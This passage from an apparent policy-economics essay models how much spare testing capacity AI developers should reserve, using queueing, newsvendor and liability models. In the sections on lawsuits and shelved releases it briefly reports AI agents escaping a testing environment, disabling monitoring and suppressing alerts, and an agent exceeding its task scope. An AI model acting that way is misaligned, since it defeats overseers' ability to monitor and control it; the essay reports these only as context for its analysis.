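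Goyal and colleagues then tried the probes on kinds of lies absent from their training, such as a model denying that it knew a dangerous fact. With all the transcripts and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. When the probes had access to hidden layers, extra training transcripts slightly lowered the average score on new lies, perhaps because the probes had specialised in the old kind. This is discouraging for anyone planning a reserve, because unplanned testing often concerns behaviour that nobody has seen before.

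The experiment leaves out much of what a developer would need to know. The researchers acknowledge that three tasks can't represent all audits, and that the language-model results come from benchmark data and a single kind of audit. Other methods might achieve more with the same inputs. The researchers also didn't vary staff or calendar time. A good red teamer might invent a jailbreak or notice that a test environment is faulty, which a probe can't do.

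"Compute" also has an unusually narrow meaning here. On the lie-detection task, a simple statistical method did about as well as the best probes almost everywhere, so it isn't surprising that larger probes helped little. The main probe experiments used roughly 3,700 GPU-hours in total, well under 1% of what OpenAI's jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 used. The results suggest that a developer should choose its reserve with particular tests in mind, because the input that limits one test may hardly matter for another. Experiments this small don't suggest that a developer could do without spare chips.

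### Why full use causes delay

Keeping testers busy all the time looks efficient, but it makes new work wait. The simplest model of a queue has a single team that takes jobs in the order they arrive. If the team can finish *μ* jobs a week on average and *λ* new ones arrive, the average time from a job's arrival to its completion is:

1 / (*μ* − *λ*) weeks, provided that *λ* is smaller than *μ*

Suppose a job takes one week of work on average, so *μ* is 1. A team that is busy half the time finishes a new job 2 weeks after it arrives, on average. At 80% use the average rises to 5 weeks, and at 90% to 10. The work still takes one week, and the rest is waiting behind other jobs, on average one at 50% use, four at 80% and nine at 90%. Queues form even though the team has enough time overall, because it can't save idle weeks for busy ones.

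The formula assumes that jobs arrive randomly and independently, that their lengths vary in a particular way (many short jobs and a few very long ones), and that every job waits as long as necessary. Frontier releases break all of these assumptions. Launches cluster, and one bad result can create several new jobs, both of which tend to lengthen queues. More uniform job lengths shorten them, so if every job took exactly one week, average turnaround at 80% use would be 3 weeks instead of 5.

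Developers also don't take jobs in order. An urgent retest can jump the queue and make routine work wait longer. The averages also describe a queue over the very long run. A team at 90% use that began with no backlog would take years to approach its ten-week average, and no launch period lasts that long. The figures are more useful for showing that delay rises steeply as the last free time disappears than for forecasting the delay to a particular release.

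Sharing work between teams reduces delays. At 80% use, two teams with a common queue would take 2.8 weeks on average, compared with 5 weeks for one team alone. Larger hospital systems also appear able to run at higher average occupancy because they pool their beds, according to *Associations between in-hospital bed occupancy and unplanned 72-h revisits*. But a developer can pool testers only if they can do one another's work. A biology team and a cybersecurity team have separate queues, so each needs some spare capacity of its own.

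Hospitals also show why a single target for all testing teams would be unwise. Bagust, Place and Posnett (1999), in *Dynamics of bed use in accommodating emergency admissions*, simulated emergency patients' demand for beds. In their 200-bed pool, immediate access began to fail at 80 to 85% average occupancy, and crises appeared at around 90%. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* rejects the later use of 85% as a safe limit for hospitals in general, because the figure applies to a 200-bed pool. The 1999 simulation also assumed an artificially small difference between summer and winter admissions, much as a testing plan might assume that launches are evenly spread.

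When work can't wait, small pools have to turn away more of it than large pools at similar levels of use. A standard formula, which assumes that patients leave if no bed is free, predicts that a 200-bed hospital pool at 90% occupancy will turn away about 1% of patients. For five interchangeable testing teams at 80% use, the same formula predicts that about 42% of urgent jobs will be turned away. Evaluation teams are few and specialised, so they probably need to keep a far larger share of their capacity free than a hospital ward does.

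### How large a reserve to hold

A testing job that isn't finished before launch is a shortfall. A developer has to choose its reserve before it knows how much unplanned testing a release will need, weighing the cost of shortfalls against the cost of preventing them. It can make this choice one team-week at a time.

Suppose it already holds *q* team-weeks. One more costs *h*, whether or not anyone uses it, and prevents a team-week of shortfall only if the need turns out to be greater than *q*. If a team-week of shortfall costs *s*, the expected saving is *s* multiplied by the chance of that happening. The extra team-week is worth holding as long as the saving exceeds *h*. The developer should therefore stop when:

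chance that the need exceeds *q* = *h* / *s*

If a shortfall costs ten times as much as holding capacity, the reserve should be large enough that the developer runs out in one release in ten. If the two cost the same, the developer should hold no reserve. The best reserve usually leaves some risk of a shortfall, because eliminating that risk would mean paying for capacity that almost never gets used.

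Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The economist Francis Edgeworth analyzed a version of it in 1888 when he calculated how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals. Ken Littlewood of the British Overseas Airways Corporation later found a similar rule for airline seats. Under his rule, an airline should sell a cheap seat early only if the fare is at least the full fare multiplied by the chance that a full-fare passenger would otherwise take the seat.

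Littlewood's version suits a developer that can't hire more testers in time. A request to book the last free team for a routine test corresponds to an early request for a cheap seat. The developer pays the salaries either way, so by refusing it loses the value of the routine test. The rule favours refusing routine tests well before a launch and accepting them as the launch approaches, because less time remains for an unexpected need to arise.

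### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented, and later sections use them too. A developer expects the unplanned testing for a release to take from 0 to 10 team-weeks, with every amount equally likely. Holding one team-week in reserve costs $100,000. Each team-week of shortfall costs the developer $200,000, but it costs everyone together, including the developer, $1 million, because most of the harm from a missed flaw falls on people outside the company.

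The developer's cost ratio is 100,000 / 200,000, or one half. The chance that the need exceeds *q* is 1 − *q*/10, which equals one half when *q* is 5, so the developer's best reserve is 5 team-weeks. For everyone together, the ratio is one tenth, so the best reserve is 9 team-weeks. The average shortfall with a reserve of *q* is (10 − *q*)² / 20 team-weeks, which gives the costs below.

| Team-weeks held | Chance of a shortfall | Average shortfall, in team-weeks | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to everyone |
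|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5 | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.25 | $750,000 | $1,750,000 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.05 | $910,000 | $950,000 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Both cost columns include the price of holding the reserve. Increasing the reserve from 5 team-weeks to 9 would cost the developer an extra $160,000 but lower everyone's combined costs by $800,000. The 5-team-week reserve falls short in half of all releases, but it still covers three quarters of the unplanned team-weeks because many of the shortfalls are small.

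The developer's choice is very sensitive to the holding cost. If holding a team-week cost $200,000, the developer would hold nothing, while the joint optimum would fall only from 9 team-weeks to 8. If interruptible work by the reserved staff or sales of spare compute brought the cost down to $50,000, the developer would hold 7.5 and the joint optimum would be 9.5. Making spare capacity useful in quiet periods could therefore narrow the gap between the developer's choice and the joint optimum, provided the developer can get the capacity back in time.

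These amounts also depend on the assumed maximum need of 10 team-weeks, which simplifies the arithmetic but doesn't exist in real testing. Suppose the average need is still 5 team-weeks, but with many small surprises and a few very large ones, so that the chance of needing more than *q* is exp(−*q*/5). The developer would then hold about 3.5 team-weeks, and the joint optimum would rise to about 11.5. At these costs, the rare large surprises have little effect on the developer's choice, but they are much of what everyone else would want it to prepare for. They are also the hardest to estimate from past releases, because a company may have seen only one or two.

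## Whether developers have reason to hold too little

In the running example, the developer's best reserve is 5 team-weeks, and the best reserve for everyone together is 9. Those are invented numbers, so they can't show that real developers hold too little. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Part of the harm from an untested flaw falls on people outside the company.
2. The company bears the full cost of idle testers and late launches.
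3. Rivals gain if the company waits.
4. More testing may bring bad news that is costly to know.

A company that counts only its own costs and benefits will therefore reserve less testing capacity than would be best for all.

Harm to outsiders is the main reason in this argument that developers would hold too little capacity, and it is the only cause of the gap between 5 and 9 in the example. Paying the full cost of idle testers would not lead a company to hold too few if it also received the full benefit of having them. Rivalry and unwelcome news could widen the gap, but it isn't obvious that they do.

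### Harm to people outside the company

The attack on Hugging Face showed that failures at AI companies can hurt outsiders. It is much less clear how the total harm is split between a developer and everyone else.

In the running example, the developer bears a fifth of the total cost of a shortfall. If it bore a share *x* instead, its best reserve would be:

10 − 1/*x* team-weeks, provided that *x* is at least one tenth

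The developer would hold 9 team-weeks if it bore all the harm from a failure, 8 if it bore half, and none if it bore a tenth or less. Raising its share from a fifth to a half closes three quarters of the gap between what it would hold and 9 team-weeks. The argument that developers have reason to hold too little is therefore much weaker if they already bear a substantial share of the harm.

A large incident could damage a developer's reputation, and a good reputation probably attracts staff and customers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists reputation as one of three commercial reasons for a company to do safety research, along with complying with regulation and making products more useful.

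Failures can also lead to lawsuits. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a considerable number of people. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these cases are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

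California wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 cases as a single violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. That would buy four team-weeks of reserve in the running example and would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. But a court might count violations differently, and the state's other demands could be far more expensive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and to change how it operates. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot did to users.

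The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attorney general's office faults the testing itself, saying OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A developer that fears such a suit has reason to pay for sealed test environments and people to monitor them, which would add to its evaluation capacity. But it could also save money and reduce its legal risk by running fewer dangerous tests.

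Lawsuits and lost reputation therefore raise the developer's share of the harm, but nobody can yet say whether that share is nearer a fifth or a half. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so this objection is weakest for flaws that could cause catastrophes, which are the ones outsiders would most want a developer to have time to find.

### Whether customers pay for safer models

A company can also profit from safety directly if its customers will pay for it. Tsoy (2026) models this mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes causes an accident, for example by giving a customer bad legal advice.

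The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates its access fee, decides how much extra safety training to do itself, and finally chooses how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses, *k* is the amount the firm adds, *a* is the cost that no training can remove, and *b* measures how expensive accidents are. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's data carries over to the firm's product, and β describes how quickly accidents fall as data increases.

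Each firm has a target for total safety and supplies whatever part of it the provider doesn't. Competition raises the target above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents also takes sales from its rivals. With five firms and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cost saving is worth about 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry. But adding firms to the market can also reduce safety, because it lowers each firm's profit and therefore the amount of safety each finds worth buying.

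The provider pays nothing for accidents in the main version of the model. It still has a reason to invest, because a safer AI model saves the firms money and the provider can recover some of that saving in fees. It can't recover all of it, so it may invest too little. Suppose the provider charges subscriptions, it gets half of the gain in each negotiation, and ρ is one half. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider will do about a quarter of what would be best for the industry, as long as the firms also do some safety training. The firms make up the difference at greater expense, so the finished products are no less safe, but nobody makes up the difference if the firms have stopped doing safety training.

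This is a fair objection to the claim that developers gain nothing from protecting others. A bank that uses an AI model will care whether the model makes expensive mistakes, and may well pay more for one that its developer has tested thoroughly. But a business whose systems an AI agent breaks into may never have bought anything from the developer. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the paper's main measure of welfare doesn't count direct harm to consumers either. When an extension adds that harm, the best level of safety investment can, oddly, fall, because safer products sell more and the additional sales cause more harm if training can't prevent most accidents.

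Tsoy also compares ways for a regulator to increase safety. Audits can enforce a minimum standard for the provider's model or for the finished products, while fines make accidents more expensive. Both raise safety without public money, but they reduce profits and might slow adoption. A very strict standard could also drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but someone has to fund them. They work best when given to the firms if the firms do some safety training, and to the provider if they do none.

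Shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability, which California's suit would create if it succeeded, raises safety when training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise it may just make the business less profitable and reduce investment.

These comparisons assume perfect enforcement, which is optimistic for product safety and even less realistic for spare testing capacity. An auditor can run a chatbot and count its mistakes, but can't easily see whether a team of testers is available.

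### Idle testers, late launches and rivals

The developer's costs may be lower than the argument suggests, since reserved staff can do other useful work in quiet periods. Some safety work also improves the product. Delaney and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback, which researchers first developed for safety but which also makes chatbots more helpful. They counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback and nine about safety evaluations. This is weak evidence that companies prefer safety work with a commercial use, because companies don't publish all their research and a count of papers doesn't show how many people worked on testing.

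Late launches complicate the argument further. If a delay is expensive, a developer has a strong reason to keep testers free, since they can deal with a surprise before it holds up the release. How much this reason matters depends on what the developer would do without free testers.

Suppose each team-week of missing tests costs the developer $150,000 if it delays the release to finish them, and $200,000 if it releases the model without them. Waiting is cheaper, so it waits, and its best reserve is about 3.3 team-weeks. Now suppose rivals appear and the cost of waiting rises to $400,000 per team-week. The developer releases the model without the missing tests, at a cost of $200,000 per team-week, and its best reserve rises to 5 team-weeks. Rivalry has made the reserve larger, but the developer now skips tests that it used to finish late. If something forced it to wait anyway, its best reserve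 would be 7.5 team-weeks.

Pressure from rivals therefore explains skipped tests better than it explains small reserves. Tsoy's model is little help here because no provider in it gains by launching first. In its sketch with several providers, competition lowers their fees and leaves their safety investment unchanged.

The evidence that rivalry has led developers to cut testing consists mostly of accusations. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleges that it put profits over safety to win an AI "arms race", according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is also suing the company, blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Neither claim has been through a trial. The testers who complained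 to journalists about short access described the shortage of time more clearly than its cause.

One recent decision is evidence to the contrary. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. OpenAI said it did this because the new agent didn't stay within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI gave up or postponed any revenue from the launch while its rivals were releasing models.

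It is hard to know how much to conclude from this. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell. It was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, which would have made another failure especially damaging. And the decision shows that OpenAI acted on a bad result it already had. A company might do that reliably and still keep too few testers available to find other problems.

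### Bad news that is costly to know

A developer would usually rather find a flaw before its customers do, as seems to have been the case with GPT-6.1 Astra. Finding one before release may mean delaying, fixing the model and testing it again, but that is usually not a good reason to test less, because the flaw exists whether or not anyone finds it. If knowing about a flaw did the company no harm in itself, the company could always ignore the result and be no worse off than if it had never run the test.

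Legal liability makes results harder to ignore. California alleges that OpenAI developed and tested advanced models "knowingly" without adequate safeguards. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Such an accusation is easier to make when internal warnings exist. California's complaint also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. One of them reports a problem that OpenAI had looked for and found, which is that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

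Suppose the findings from testing cost the developer an average of $75,000 per team-week in legal exposure. Avoiding a team-week of shortfall is then worth $125,000 to the developer instead of $200,000, so its best reserve falls from 5 team-weeks to 2. The best reserve for everyone together stays at 9 team-weeks if the $75,000 is just money the developer pays to someone else.

Not knowing about a problem also carries legal risk for developers. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment, and of lacking transparency. If courts punish a failure to look as severely as a failure to act, developers lose the reason to avoid bad news. For now, the lawsuits make this premise plausible, but they aren't evidence that any developer has kept its testing small to avoid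 finding problems.

### When a weak minimum lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how requiring a minimum, an obvious remedy if developers reserve too little, can make things worse. The paper models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use.

The regulator first announces the minimum safety level that each company must reach. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. The developer brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it further. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Either company can walk away, and then both get nothing.

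In the simplest case, revenue equals the final safety level and the companies split it evenly. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to bring safety to at least 0.49, which is slightly below the unregulated level. The developer can then add nothing, knowing that the specialist will have to supply the full 0.49. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a very small profit, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

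| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the companies split revenue evenly, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist lowers final safety. Below 0.375, the developer ignores the rule because it would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. A minimum above 0.50 can't lower safety, since any product that meets it is safer than the unregulated one. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum lowers safety however the companies share the revenue, as long as each gets a part. The proof depends on the shape of the cost curves, although they expect similar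 curves to give the same result.

Minimums for both companies can leave both better off, as the last row of the table shows. Without them, the companies wouldn't reach this outcome, because the developer couldn't trust the specialist to keep a promise to add 0.50. If the developer added 0.50 voluntarily, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by keeping its promise, and the developer would end up with less than it had at the start.

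Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect because the two models make different assumptions about how the later company behaves. Tsoy's firms aim for a certain total, so they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, and a minimum below that total changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same amount whatever the developer has done, so a developer that cuts back loses revenue unless a rule forces the specialist to fill the gap. Whether a weak minimum backfires in practice depends on which model better describes real companies, and neither paper tests this.

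The mechanism could also apply to testing. If a law required hospitals to test AI products before using them but required nothing of the developer, the developer might rely on the hospitals for some tests it would otherwise have run itself. The same could happen if a rule guaranteed a minimum of outside evaluation but left the developer's own testing unregulated.

The analogy has limits. In both models, one company's safety work can replace another's, but a hospital can't examine an AI model's training checkpoints or find out whether it would help someone make a weapon. Both models also assume that everyone knows how much safety a given effort will produce, so there would be no point in keeping any effort in reserve. They are useful for thinking about who will do the planned tests, but much less useful for deciding how many testers to keep free.

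### The people who choose the release date

The managers who decide how much to reserve can have different incentives from the company as a whole. Suppose a release manager pays for the reserve from her own budget but expects to change jobs before half the cost of any failure arrives. In the running example, she would count a team-week of shortfall as $100,000, the same as the cost of holding a team-week in reserve. She would therefore hold none, although the company would want her to hold 5. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date would have even less reason to hold a reserve, while one who expects to be blamed for a public failure might hold more than the company wants.

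Testers may ask for more time than the company needs, because more time brings more findings and less risk of missing something embarrassing. They also have a reason to hide free time, because managers may cut or reassign people who look idle. A team could protect itself by filling its reserve with routine tests, and the company would lose its spare capacity without anyone having decided to give it up. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If so, testers who needed more time might not have asked for it.

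Whether an outside evaluator prefers a delay depends on its contract. An evaluator paid by the week gains from a delay, while one paid a fixed fee gains by finishing early. One that depends on its reputation may want to publish while the model is still in the news. All of them want the developer to invite them back, which gives them a reason not to hold up a launch. Rules on pay and independence could change some of this. This reasoning is based on what evaluators stand to gain, not on evidence of how they have behaved.

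In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators that give them extensive access to its internal models and systems. METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings. Work that continues over months gives an evaluator less stake in any one release date, but it may also make the evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

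## Prices and payments for keeping capacity free

No published scheme appears to pay anyone to keep AI evaluation capacity free. Developers pay only for tests, and several proposals for government or industry funding would likewise pay only for more tests. Anyone designing such a scheme has to use models from other industries, which have paid for reserve power plants, vaccine factories and drug reviewers.

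A company can influence its own managers by charging product teams an internal price for testers and compute. An outside funder could offer the company a standby payment for each team-week it keeps free, whether or not anyone uses it. A regulator could charge the company for each team-week of shortfall.

### An internal price for testers and compute

If testers go to whoever asks first, a product manager has no reason to leave any free for a colleague's emergency. Charging for testers' time makes her compare the value of a routine test with the value of keeping them free.

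In the running example, the developer holds 5 team-weeks in reserve, and each team-week of shortfall costs it $200,000. Suppose a product team wants one of the five for a test that could wait. With 4 team-weeks left, the average shortfall rises from 1.25 team-weeks to 1.8. The extra 0.55 costs the company $110,000 on average, so the product team should pay that much for the booking. The last remaining team-week should cost $190,000, because the company would almost certainly need it. As the launch approaches without a surprise, the price should fall because the company is less likely to need the reserved time, just as airlines release unsold seats when late bookings become less likely.

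These prices cover only what the company stands to lose. If they included harm to outsiders, the first booking would cost $550,000. An internal price can therefore help a company use its 5 team-weeks sensibly, but it gives the company no reason to hold 9.

Charging release managers for every test could also do damage, because it gives them a reason to order fewer. The company could avoid this by giving each release its planned tests free and charging only for bookings that use reserved capacity.

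A price may also fail to clear a queue for compute. *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling* (Yan, Yorulmaz and colleagues, 2026) models a cloud platform whose users see the price and the delay before deciding how much work to submit. Some users give up when the queue gets long. Others respond only to the price, and each submits *w*/*P* − 1 jobs per period, where *P* is the price and *w* measures how much they value the work. If these users alone submit more jobs than the chips can process, the queue grows forever.

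Suppose half the teams in a company run overnight jobs of this kind, *w* is 4, and managers cap the price at 1. Those teams each submit 3 jobs a day, which averages 1.5 per team across the company. If the chips can process only 1.2 per team, the backlog grows every day, and the company would need more chips or a price above about 1.18 to stop it. A company that caps its internal price to keep product teams happy could end up with no free compute.

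### Standby payments and shortfall charges

Holding a team-week costs the developer $100,000. With a standby payment of $80,000, it bears only $20,000 of that, so it keeps adding team-weeks until:

chance that the need exceeds *q* = 20,000 / 200,000 = 0.1

This happens at 9 team-weeks, the best reserve for everyone together.

A shortfall charge of $800,000 leaves the holding cost alone and raises the cost of each missing team-week from $200,000 to $1 million. The developer then stops when:

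chance that the need exceeds *q* = 100,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1

This is 9 team-weeks again, but different people pay.

| Instrument | Team-weeks held | Developer's expected cost | Funder or regulator | Expected harm to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $750,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,750,000 |
| Standby payment of $80,000 | 9 | $190,000 | pays $720,000 | $40,000 | $950,000 |
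| Shortfall charge of $800,000 | 9 | $950,000 | receives $40,000 | $40,000 | $950,000 |

The standby payment makes the developer $560,000 better off, and the charge makes it $200,000 worse off. The regulator collects very little from the charge because the developer rarely runs short.

Much of the standby payment, $400,000, goes to the 5 team-weeks that the developer would have held anyway. A funder could instead pay only for team-weeks beyond the fifth, which would cost $320,000 and still bring the reserve to 9. But the funder would have to know that the developer would otherwise hold 5, and the developer would have an incentive to claim that it would hold none.

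The two instruments also require different information. The right shortfall charge equals the harm that a missing team-week does to outsiders, whatever it costs to hold testers. The right standby payment equals the holding cost multiplied by the outsiders' share of the total harm, here 80%. If reserved staff did useful work in quiet periods, so that holding a team-week really cost $50,000, the payment should be $40,000. With a payment of $80,000, the developer would profit from every idle team-week and would offer as many as the funder would buy.

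The charge works better if the developer can delay a launch. Suppose waiting for missing tests costs it $400,000 per team-week. A developer that receives the standby payment and runs out of testers will still release the model without those tests, because skipping them costs it only $200,000. Under the charge, skipping them costs $1 million, so it waits. It holds 7.5 team-weeks instead of 9 but drops no tests.

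The charge works only if someone recognises a shortfall, and usually only the developer's own testers know which tests a release needed and didn't get. The missing retest of GPT-5.5 became public because OpenAI disclosed it, and an outside body had been doing the testing. A developer facing a charge might stop disclosing such gaps or declare that a quick check was enough.

If the regulator noticed only one shortfall in four, the expected charge would be $200,000 and the developer would hold 7.5 team-weeks. The regulator could raise the charge to $3.2 million to make up for the missed cases, but that would give the developer more reason to hide shortfalls. A standby payment has a similar problem, since the funder has to check that the idle team-weeks exist.

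Payments to outside evaluators also must not depend on what they find. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories say that evaluators should accept no payment or reward contingent on their findings. A flat standby payment meets this condition, but a bonus for each flaw found or a fee that the developer can withhold after unfavorable findings does not.

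### What reserved compute could have earned

Customers might have paid far more to use the reserved chips than the chips cost. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. That is $6.84 for each dollar spent on serving. Anthropic also told investors that customer demand exceeds its available compute, so it could probably have sold more.

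The average is a useful upper estimate of what one more chip would earn, because the next customer may pay less and partner fees and marketing take part of the revenue. Suppose that $10,000 of the $100,000 holding cost is for compute that would otherwise have brought in $68,400. The true holding cost is then about $158,000. The developer's best reserve falls from 5 team-weeks to 2.1, while the best reserve for everyone falls only from 9 to 8.4. A standby payment of $80,000 raises the developer's best reserve to only 6.1.

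Buying compute only after a surprise may not save money either. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its capacity, and says this typically costs more per unit. The company can also use chips that one release leaves idle for other work. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive. Anthropic also told investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. In a sample week in July, the company used 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety.

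A developer could take the reserved compute from capability research, the work of making models more powerful, instead of from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources of compute for safety research. Taking compute from customers reduces the services they receive now, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when that research ends and its chips can serve customers.

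Capability research is the cheaper source of compute if customers would gain little from the chips it frees when it ends. In Gan's baseline, this holds if customers would then have less than 63.5% of all compute. The size of the research programme also matters, because taking a given amount of compute delays a large programme less. At one laboratory, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. Using those figures, Gan finds capability research cheaper even if customers could use every chip it frees.

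Gan's model covers safety research rather than idle capacity. Research builds knowledge that keeps its value, whereas an unused hour of testing capacity is lost. The model also describes a single laboratory in an imagined period of very rapid progress, with assumed probabilities of catastrophe. But it does weaken the excuse that a developer can't reserve chips for testing because customers want them. The developer may be able to take the chips from its next training run instead, which would harm those customers less.

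### Filling the reserve with interruptible work

A developer can also reduce the cost of reserved chips by selling time on them for work that it can interrupt. The major AI providers already sell delayed processing, typically at half price, to customers who can wait up to a day.

Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, calculates what this "spot" work should cost when a provider can change the price every 15 minutes. The best spot price is:

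(price of immediate service + cost of spare capacity) / 2

The cost of spare capacity includes electricity and what the chips could earn from other work. When many chips are idle, this cost is close to zero and the formula gives the familiar half price. When chips are scarce, the spot price should rise. On Zhu's simulated fleet, the spot price for the largest model reached 60% of the normal price at the evening peak. Charging half price all day lost only 1.8% of the profit from spot work, all of it in four busy hours. The exact formula depends on Zhu's assumption about what customers are willing to pay, but scarce capacity should cost more under other assumptions too.

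Customers can pay less if their work can wait until demand is low. On a simulated day of heavy demand, the highest spot price for work due within 15 minutes was 78% of one model's normal price, compared with 53% for work due within four hours.

Providers also keep extra chips ready in case demand exceeds their forecast, which is another newsvendor problem. It is worth holding more chips if the unused capacity can be sold on the spot market. Without spot sales, Zhu's provider should accept a 5.8 to 7.7% chance of running short, depending on the model. If spot sales can cover half the cost of a chip, the optimal chance of running short falls to between 3.0 and 4.0%.

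The running example works in the same way. If an unused team-week earns *v* from interruptible work, the developer should stop adding team-weeks when:

chance that the need exceeds *q* = (*h* − *v*) / (*s* − *v*)

With *v* at $40,000, the developer's best reserve rises from 5 team-weeks to 6.25, and the joint optimum rises from 9 to about 9.4. This assumes that the capacity always comes back in time. If, in more than about 9% of releases, a surprise arrives while the whole reserve is still tied up in other work, the developer would do better to leave the reserve idle. For the developer and outsiders together, the limit is about 3.5%, because a late reserve hurts outsiders more than it hurts the developer.

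A provider can quickly reclaim chips from spot work. Zhu's provider can pause spot work at any moment, and loading a different model takes between 30 seconds and 5 minutes. In a simulated power shortage, the fleet cut its two-hour volume of spot work from 6.9 billion tokens to 1.2 billion and still served all its immediate customers.

A testing reserve may need the chips for much longer. A search like OpenAI's for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 can occupy a thousand chips for weeks, whereas most of Zhu's simulations give spot work a two-hour deadline. The developer would have to stop accepting spot work for that long, which it can do if it hasn't promised capacity weeks ahead. Some tests also need sealed machines, and the handover could take days if the developer has to isolate and check the hardware before testing a model that is good at hacking.

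Testing surprises often come just before a launch, when the company also needs chips for new customers. In Zhu's simulation, a launch doubles the demand for one model. Raising the spot price alone left as many customers unserved as keeping it fixed, and only moving chips from one model to another solved the problem. The simulated provider always serves immediate customers first. A developer that wants a reliable testing reserve would have to decide before the launch to put urgent tests ahead of those customers.

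People are harder to interrupt than chips, so the safest work for reserved staff has no deadline before the launch and keeps them familiar with the model about to be released.

In Zhu's simulated week, changing prices and moving chips raised the provider's profit by 7.4% compared with fixed half prices, and spot customers also gained. This is encouraging, but only the daily pattern of demand comes from real data. The fleet, prices and emergencies are illustrative.

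### Paying power plants to stand by

Some power plants run only when demand is exceptionally high. They have to recover a year's fixed costs in a few hours, but regulators often cap the price of electricity in those hours. Suppose a plant has fixed costs of $70,000 per megawatt a year and earns $900 above its fuel costs for each megawatt-hour it sells at the cap. It needs about 78 hours a year at that price to break even. In a mild year it won't get that many, which leaves a shortfall that economists call "missing money".

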